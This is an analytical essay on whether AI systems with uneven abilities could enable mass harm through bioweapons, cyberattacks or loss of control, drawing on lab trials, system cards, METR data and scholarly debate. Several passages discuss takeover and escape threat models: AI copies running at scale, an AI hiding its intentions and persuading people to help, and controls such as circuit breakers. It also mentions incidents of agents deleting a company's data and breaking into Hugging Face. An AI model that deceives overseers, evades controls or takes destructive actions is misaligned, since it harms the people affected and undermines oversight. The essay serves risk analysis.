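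Textbooks, search engines and online videos also make skills easier to learn, and they haven't led to mass attacks. The objection therefore depends partly on how much an AI can add to what people could already learn from the internet.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

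The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was one that scientists use in gene therapy and don't consider a cause of disease. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

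The main test was whether people could complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI making success 2.6 times as likely.

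The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It found no significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule one out.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step, except for one.

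Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 therefore looks unlikely, at least for beginners working in these conditions. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they hadn't planned the analysis before the trial.

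The difficulties were partly practical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment in a way that text can't. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to spot such mistakes. People who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

The trial also left out several obstacles a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or connect the separate tasks into one project. But they had to work alone and couldn't study outside the sessions. A group with a trained biologist would face neither restriction, and the trial didn't test how much AI would help such a group.

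Most of the trial also took place before the release of GPT-5, and AI companies have since released several generations of stronger models. Hong and colleagues point to newer specialised biology tools that make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Such errors were one of the main problems their participants had. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

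### Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons

Companies test their own models for these dangers before release. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This precaution doesn't conflict with a trial that found no clear benefit from AI help.

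Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The thresholds therefore depend on who the model is helping as well as on the information it can provide.

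In mid-2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model had reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could still significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, again places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives that model the same classification. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

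Anthropic's November tests of Mythos 5.2 give a better idea of what those weaknesses are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

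But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Epoch AI found similarly poor judgement in models doing its staff's work. Here, that poor judgement seems to offer some protection, though less if the user is an expert who can recognise and discard bad ideas.

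Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for new tests, more exercises with human participants, and independent assessments. It reports no known new automated test for the higher threshold since May 2026.

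Anthropic also sets the thresholds for its own products. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that it had updated the threshold for new weapons by August. A revision can make a threshold stricter or clearer, so the update isn't evidence of cheating. But outsiders have good reason to want an independent check on a judgement that Anthropic itself calls uncertain.

Safeguards can limit how much of a model's ability people can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Someone with bad intentions would therefore get less help from Fable than from Mythos.

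Deciding what to block is difficult because the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, after its filters had stopped too much harmless work. It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that a month later the company announced it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's latest models have stronger safeguards against such research.

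Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether those scientists wanted to build a weapon. But they had scientific training, so the trial with novices is weak evidence of how much an AI could have helped them.

### Cyberattacks and influence campaigns

Attackers are already using AI to break into computer systems. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined software designed to test an organisation's defences with cheap open models or with access to other models from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission.

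According to the NCSC, AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no abilities that a typical attacker couldn't already get. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what hostile groups want. In most of these cases, people still provide the motive.

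Familiar methods can still do a lot of harm. An attacker who can test every poorly protected hospital in a country, instead of a handful, will harm more of them even with an old method. The NCSC was also describing attacks by ordinary criminals and hostile groups, who may not have the best models. OpenAI's agent used a previously unknown flaw when it broke into Hugging Face in July. But finding a new flaw is easier than inventing a new kind of attack, and Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

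The NCSC's warnings have become stronger since its November report. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, says that progress in leading models changes the risk for all organisations. The NCSC had already forecast in *Cyber chief* that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack could cause serious harm if it cut off electricity or medical care, but the attacks reported so far fall far short of the threshold of ten million deaths.

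There is less evidence about manipulation on a mass scale. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing in experiments, but persuading volunteers is much easier than starting a war. Anthropic tests whether its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. This result ranks the models but doesn't show how many real people any of them could influence.

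### How defences change the threshold

How dangerous an ability is depends on the defences against it. Sotala points out that the skill an attacker needs to use biological weapons depends on how well the world can detect and contain an outbreak. A model can therefore become more or less dangerous as defences change, even if its test scores stay the same.

In cybersecurity, AI can both lower and raise the threshold for mass harm. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warns that AI can find and exploit long-neglected flaws on an enormous scale, but he also says it helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of early November, experts hadn't seen attacks rise as quickly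 as the number of known flaws.

These repairs protect only the organisations that install them. A model that can no longer break into a well-run bank may still be able to break into a small hospital with old software. The outages at US banks and the NSA in November suggest that installing repairs too quickly is also dangerous.

Biological defences usually take longer to improve than software defences. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas protecting people from a new pathogen may require developing a vaccine and making and delivering billions of doses. If AI improved attack and defence equally, attackers could still have an advantage until the defences were in place. Governments can make an attack harder without changing any AI model, for example by monitoring for outbreaks, storing protective equipment and requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders.

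### What extinction would require

Some critics accept that AI could kill many people but consider extinction very unlikely. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligence would face many physical limits. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment, and that none of these applies to current AI.

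People provide AI with electricity, chips and data centres, so an AI that killed everyone would cut off its own supply. To survive without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues think that building these would take a long time, and that each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. The decision to give an AI control of weapons is another checkpoint. An AI that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but people can refuse to give it that control.

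The main reply is that AI may not depend on people forever. Companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to automate these industries, and each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. Checkpoints work only if people notice the danger and are willing to act. Australia's government, for example, kept Robodebt running for years despite repeated warnings. A superintelligence might also hide its intentions or persuade people to help it. This last point is weaker for systems with limited abilities, because an AI with poor judgement might not be able to deceive everyone for years.

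*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, explains in more detail how hard it would be to cause human extinction. Vermeer's team studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population.

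The team did find extinction possible through a combination of pathogens or a huge release of powerful greenhouse gases, but thought neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed to kill the survivors. Vermeer thinks an AI missing any of these four would fail, but considers it plausible that someone could build one with all of them.

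Killing ten million people would require much less. An AI could help a person start a pandemic without having a motive to kill, controlling a laboratory or being able to survive the collapse of society. The person could provide the motive and the laboratory, and the pathogen would spread without further help from either of them. Richards and colleagues themselves call mass death from the misuse of AI that isn't superintelligent "a real possibility". They also think an accident involving nuclear weapons is more likely with a flawed, less intelligent system than with a superintelligence.

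Their checkpoints would be less useful against harms like these. Nobody could overlook the automation of the world's mines and chip factories, but a small group using an AI model in an existing laboratory might go unnoticed.

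## Can tools, copies and speed make up for missing abilities?

A small group using an AI model in an existing laboratory would still face steps that the model does badly. Those weaknesses protect people only if nothing else can make up for them. A software tool, repeated attempts, or a person who is good at those steps might do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. The comparison is a good one because mental abilities depend on each other. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory. A system that reasons badly about what it sees will struggle to operate complicated software through a screen. A serious weakness in one ability can therefore cause failures in many tasks that seem unrelated to it.

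But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one of its strengths, or an outside tool, to cover for a weakness. They warn that these workarounds are brittle and make a system look more general than it is.

That is a fair objection to calling such a system an AGI, but it's less reassuring about harm, because a workaround can be enough to cause it. A burglar who can't pick locks can still get in with a stolen key. An engine can't borrow a part from another car, but a language model can use a calculator for arithmetic, much as people get a lot of their power from tools. So it helps to look at how well each workaround works.

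### Long contexts, notes and search

To make up for a model's lack of long-term memory, software keeps a record of the conversation, files and results so far. Whenever the model has to continue, the software puts this record into its context window, the text it can work with at once, so the model behaves as though it remembered. Programmers use this to let an agent work on all the code of a large project.

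But the record keeps growing. Suppose an agent adds one page to its record at every step and rereads all of it each time. By the hundredth step it has read 5,050 pages to write 100. Software can avoid repeating some of that processing, but Hendrycks and colleagues still call the method inefficient and expensive. Too much text can also overload the model's attention, so that it misses something in the record. They don't think the method can handle tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

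Taking notes uses less computing power. The agent writes a summary, clears everything else and carries on from there. Epoch AI's board-game tests suggest that this can improve an agent's play over ten games. But the agent loses whatever it leaves out, so one that is bad at judging what matters will take bad notes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a true long-term memory might instead be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

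Search makes up for unreliable knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from those passages instead of from what it learned in training, which reduces hallucinations. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no memory of its own experience that it can update. Search helps with recall, but it is a poor replacement for learning from experience.

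Search also helps only when the model recognises that it needs to look something up. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was good at searching files, but it apparently guessed that its command was safe instead of checking.

Reynolds suggests removing these workarounds to reveal which abilities a model lacks. A model that remembers a user's preferences only while they are in its context window has learned nothing lasting. Similarly, if a model answers accurately with a database but hallucinates without one, its accuracy on the test came from the database.

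This is a sensible way to find out what the model itself can do. To judge danger, though, we need to know whether anyone could take the aid away from the person using it. A company can cut off a customer's access to its search service, but it can't do much about someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers with their own documents. Aids do have one safety advantage, which is that investigators can read them. A lesson recorded in an agent's notes is much easier to find than one stored in the model's weights.

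### One weak step in a task of twenty

An example with invented numbers helps compare the engine view with the workaround view. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI has a 95% chance of getting each one right, regardless of how it does on the others.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps at 95% | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
| One step drops to 10% | 0.95¹⁹ × 0.10 | 4% |
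| One step at 10%, the other 19 perfect | 1 × 0.10 | 10% |
| A person does the weak step at 90% | 0.95¹⁹ × 0.90 | 34% |
| Ten independent tries at the whole task, without the person | 1 − (1 − 0.038)¹⁰ | 32% |
| Ten tries, with a one-in-five chance that each failure ends the effort | 0.038 × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁹), where r = 0.962 × 0.8 | 15% |

At first, the results support the engine view. A single weak step cuts the chance of success from 36% to 4%, and perfecting every other step raises it only to 10%. A developer could spend years improving the AI's strengths and gain less than by fixing that one weakness.

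If a person then takes over the weak step, the chance of success returns almost to where it started. The AI would still score terribly on a test of that ability, so anyone relying on the score would badly underestimate what the AI and the person can do together. The same is true when a person supplies the planning or the motive that an AI lacks.

Repeated tries work nearly as well as the person if a failure doesn't prevent further tries. Ten tries help much less if each failure may end the effort. In the formula, r is the chance that a try fails but the effort survives it. Even with unlimited tries, such an effort would succeed only about 16% of the time, because something would usually stop it first. For example, a company might notice a hacker's attack and close the hole. Many failed break-ins bring no such response, so the attacker can keep trying. A plot that needs people, materials and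 a building is much harder to repeat after someone discovers it.

Retrying only the weak step would be even more efficient. At 10% a try, 22 tries have about a 90% chance of at least one success, which matches the person's chance. But the AI has to know which try worked. That is immediately clear when the step is writing a program that either runs or crashes, but not when it is writing a research plan. Hong also saw models prefer their own work, which suggests that they may be poor judges of their own attempts.

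The calculation also assumes that each try is independent. If the AI fails for the same reason every time, trying again doesn't help. Real results seem to include both independent and repeated failures. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, discusses 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Repeated tries would therefore help with the ten tasks it solved only sometimes, but might not help with the five it never solved.

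A hospital that wants to use the model needs it to work every time, so the important figure is four out of 19. That figure is closer to 14 for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

### How many workers could a training run supply?

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. In his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that is no smarter than people but can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training it would take so much computing power that, once training ended, its developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and work out how to run more copies on each one.

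A rule of thumb shows why there is so much computing power to spare. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text often a little shorter than a word. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because each value is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, with 2N used to make a prediction and about 4N to work out how to adjust the values. The full training therefore takes about 6ND operations. At 2N operations per token, the same computing power could produce about 3D tokens, or three times as much text as the model trained on.

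Converting tokens into worker-years requires more assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose the model trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the developer could process 90 trillion more. Suppose also that a person works 2,000 hours a year and that the AI needs 20,000 tokens, read or written, to do an hour of the person's work. One worker-year then takes 40 million tokens, so 90 trillion tokens would provide about 2.25 million worker-years.

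An agent that reasons at length, rereads its files and tries things several times might need a million tokens for that hour instead. The total then falls to 45,000 worker-years, which is still more skilled labour than any criminal group could hire, but far below Karnofsky's several hundred million. To reach even 300 million worker-years with the agent that uses fewer tokens, the model would have to train on about 4,000 trillion tokens. Karnofsky took his estimates from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, in which training takes far more computing power, relative to running the finished system, than it does in this example.

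It isn't clear how much the exact number of copies matters. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but suggests that such large numbers aren't critical to it. Access to computing power probably matters more, because running the copies takes chips and electricity. A developer with a huge data centre could run millions of copies, while a thief who stole the same model might only be able to run a few dozen.

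The bigger difficulty in applying Karnofsky's argument to uneven systems is that it assumes the AI can do any remote job. If it can't, the worker-years are available only for the work it can do. A million copies of a model that is good at finding security flaws could examine a million programs, but if the model can't recognise a bad plan, having the copies vote won't produce a good one.

Copies of one model have all had the same training, so there is no reason to expect them to vary as much as a human workforce. If 100 people with different backgrounds check a plan for a fatal mistake, and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting it, at least one of them almost certainly will. If 100 copies of a model each have the same 10% chance but share a blind spot, so that either all of them see the mistake or none does, the chance that it is spotted is still 10%. Real copies fall somewhere in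 between, because different instructions, notes and random choices make them behave a little differently.

Using models from different developers should help. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have different strengths, so a team that used both could give each the work it does best. But developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models probably all share some blind spots.

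### What speed can and can't do

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a future AI for which the resources used to train it could run millions of copies. Each copy could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or the software it has to use may not respond that fast.

Waiting can severely limit how much time a faster AI saves. If a project takes a person 60 days of reading, planning and analysis and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that does the mental work 50 times as fast still needs about 41 days. Any further increase in speed would save at most about one more day. But a project that involves only writing and running software could speed up almost as much as the AI's work does, at least until it has to wait for other programs.

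People can already buy some of this speed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic will run Claude Fable 5.2 about 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If Fable could do the mental work and matched the person's pace at normal speed, the faster setting would cut the same 100-day project to 64 days.

Speed helps with a missing ability mainly by allowing more attempts in the time available. A method that works once in a hundred tries becomes practical if each try is quick and the system can tell when it has succeeded. Speed doesn't help a system that is always wrong in the same way. It can also make a mistake more harmful by leaving people less time to react, as when Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes and PocketOS had nine seconds.

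### How long can agents work?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR timed people on a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself might finish in five minutes.

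In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In METR's coding and optimisation tests, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who took them.

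A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most work. If a model were equally likely to make a mistake that makes the task fail in every hour, a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task would mean about an 80% chance for a nine-hour task and only 13% for one that takes a person two working weeks. Real tasks may not follow this pattern, because some have one very hard step and others give the model many chances to correct itself. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat 27 hours as how long someone can safely leave an agent alone.

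Models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for successful attempts. That works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

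In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an analyst who posts as ErnestScribbler reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between one person and another, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

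The doublings may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

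### What happens with real work

Agents have shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how often agents completed research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

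Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which involves watching a model's training for signs of trouble. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This suggests that an AI system's abilities can vary a great deal even within a category like "coding".

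Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data like these contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. He used Epoch AI's benchmark index to estimate the horizons that METR's method would give. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of performance in an office. But METR's and OpenAI's measures aren't quite comparable. A METR task comes with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while a real task may depend on things that only a colleague knows. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to give their agents, and may choose harder tasks as the agents improve. And OpenAI's figures leave out any task where the agent needed help, even one useful hint.

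Such hints are common. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cites an earlier OpenAI study, which found that over six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the weak-step example, a person's help restored most of the lost chance of success, and OpenAI's researchers seem to give that kind of help routinely. The OpenAI study, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, also says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

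More AI labour doesn't translate directly into more results. eWeek points out that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that other changes could explain this, including a substantial increase in available computing power. OpenAI itself expects other bottlenecks to keep overall research progress slower than its figures for agents might suggest.

Hong and colleagues designed Epoch AI's tests of office work so that models would have to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. They found that a model could satisfy most of the grading criteria and still never meet the standard for an employee. Doing most of a job well isn't enough if the missing part includes the main finding. Two Claude models did reach the level expected of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so a person could probably have turned some of this work into something usable.

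These results suggest that copies and speed help more with some kinds of harm than with others. Breaking into a computer resembles METR's checkable tasks, because the attacker knows at once whether the login worked, can usually try again and can run many copies against many targets. Planning a secret operation over several months is more like Epoch's office work, because it takes good judgement about what matters, nobody can check most of the decisions until it's too late, and a thousand copies with the same poor judgement could all approve the same bad plan.

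## Does greater ability bring greater power?

Many warnings about AI assume that a system with greater mental abilities will gain more power over the world. If that is wrong, people could let AI improve and still keep it fairly harmless by limiting its access. The dispute over this assumption began with superintelligence, but it also affects how much to worry about an AI that is brilliant at some things and poor at others.

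### Humans, chimpanzees and mice

Carlsmith begins his case for concern about AI with what humans have done to the planet. No other species has built anything like Tokyo or the Large Hadron Collider. He attributes this to a loose group of mental abilities, such as planning, learning and cooperating, which people use along with the culture and technology they inherit. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions. If that is because humans have better minds, people who build minds much better than their own could end up in the chimpanzees' position.

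This argument works only if minds can be much better than human ones. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer chip can run through two billion cycles in that second, about ten million times faster. Carlsmith takes this comparison from Nick Bostrom. Speed alone doesn't determine how well a computer thinks, because one cycle does very little and the brain has about 100 billion neurons working at once. But it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had happened to produce the best mind that physics allows. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, states flatly that "there isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities."

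In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to gain power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. An AI with only the first could use it to acquire the others.

Carlsmith himself calls the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never ruled them. Human control over other species also has limits, and a person with no education and no help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. He thinks it matters more that people can shape the AI systems they build, though perhaps not well enough, while chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

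Carlsmith adds in a note that the comparison with humans and chimpanzees may apply only to an AI that can do more of what human minds do than his threshold of "advanced capabilities" requires. Humans are better than chimpanzees at almost every kind of planning, teaching and cooperation. An AI that is better than people at hacking and mathematics, but worse at judging a research plan, doesn't have such a broad advantage. The chimpanzees' fate is therefore a better reason to worry about some future system than about GPT-6 Astra.

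The writer David Chapman objects in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that gave humans power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of changes in culture. The industrial revolution then increased human power enormously, almost certainly without any increase in innate intelligence.

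Chapman probably underrates early humans, who had spread across most of the continents and hunted animals far larger than themselves long before they farmed. But he's right that a good brain alone didn't produce cities or engines. Chimpanzees had just as long to accumulate a culture like ours and didn't, so human mental abilities were probably necessary but not sufficient for human power.

An AI wouldn't have to spend as long as people did accumulating knowledge, because a language model's training text already contains much of what people have written down. But that text doesn't include skills that nobody has put into words, and a model doesn't come with laboratories, factories or the right to sign contracts.

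### The two-step chain

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these tools and institutions matter most. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society the way earlier technologies did, over decades and under human control. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity.

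Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should worry about an AI's power, not its intelligence. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Compared with those ancestors, people today are already "superintelligent". AI is another of their tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

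They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, the fear of losing control assumes two steps. First, greater ability gives AI systems more power. Then the powerful systems act against human interests, and people can no longer stop them. Preventing the disaster means blocking either step.

People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody could keep a sufficiently able AI from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means making sure that an AI's values don't turn it against people. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think society can control how much power AI gets, and they are sceptical of alignment as a main defence.

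A firm faces a similar choice with its bookkeeper. It can require a second signature on large payments and hire an outsider to check the books, even though it can't see into the bookkeeper's mind and has no reason to stop them from getting better at accounting. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists comparable controls for AI, including audits, live monitoring, "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

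These controls would have helped in some of the cases described earlier. A circuit breaker could have stopped Knight Capital's router within seconds, and least privilege would have kept PocketOS's token from deleting any data. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can often prevent a system's abilities from causing damage. But neither company had the control it needed, although the idea was familiar and the failure was expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason firms adopt controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. These two cases suggest that firms may learn this only after the damage has happened.

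The argument also leaves out some important cases. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because much of it is secret and armed forces face unusual pressures. A chain that ends with people losing control also doesn't describe a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital, since the criminal stays in control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against misuse by protecting its targets. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message no matter how capable the AI that wrote it is. Protecting targets works better against fraud than against a new pathogen.

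### Alexander's reply

The blogger and doctor Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He belongs to the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years.

Scott Alexander thinks people will give AI influence much faster than "AI as Normal Technology" predicts. The paper examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a suspect will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander replies that these examples describe the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. Many of these doctors hadn't waited for a hospital's approval. He also cites a survey in which 51% of government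 employees used AI every day or several times a week.

The figures show how quickly AI can gain influence, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice can still ignore it. The figures are weaker evidence of how quickly AI will gain the right to act without a person's approval, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor think society can withhold.

Alexander also defends the idea that one mind can be more intelligent than another. He cites a half-joking paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which applies the usual objections to superintelligence to size and "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size has many dimensions and it isn't obvious whether a very long, thin snake is. Similarly, Alexander says, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent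 than a tree shrew.

That is a good answer if the AI, like the jumbo jet, beats people at nearly everything. Today's systems are more like the snake, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking all minds on one scale still applies to them.

The sharpest disagreement is over Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Many events depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best human teams, helped by simple software, are already close to the lowest possible error rate.

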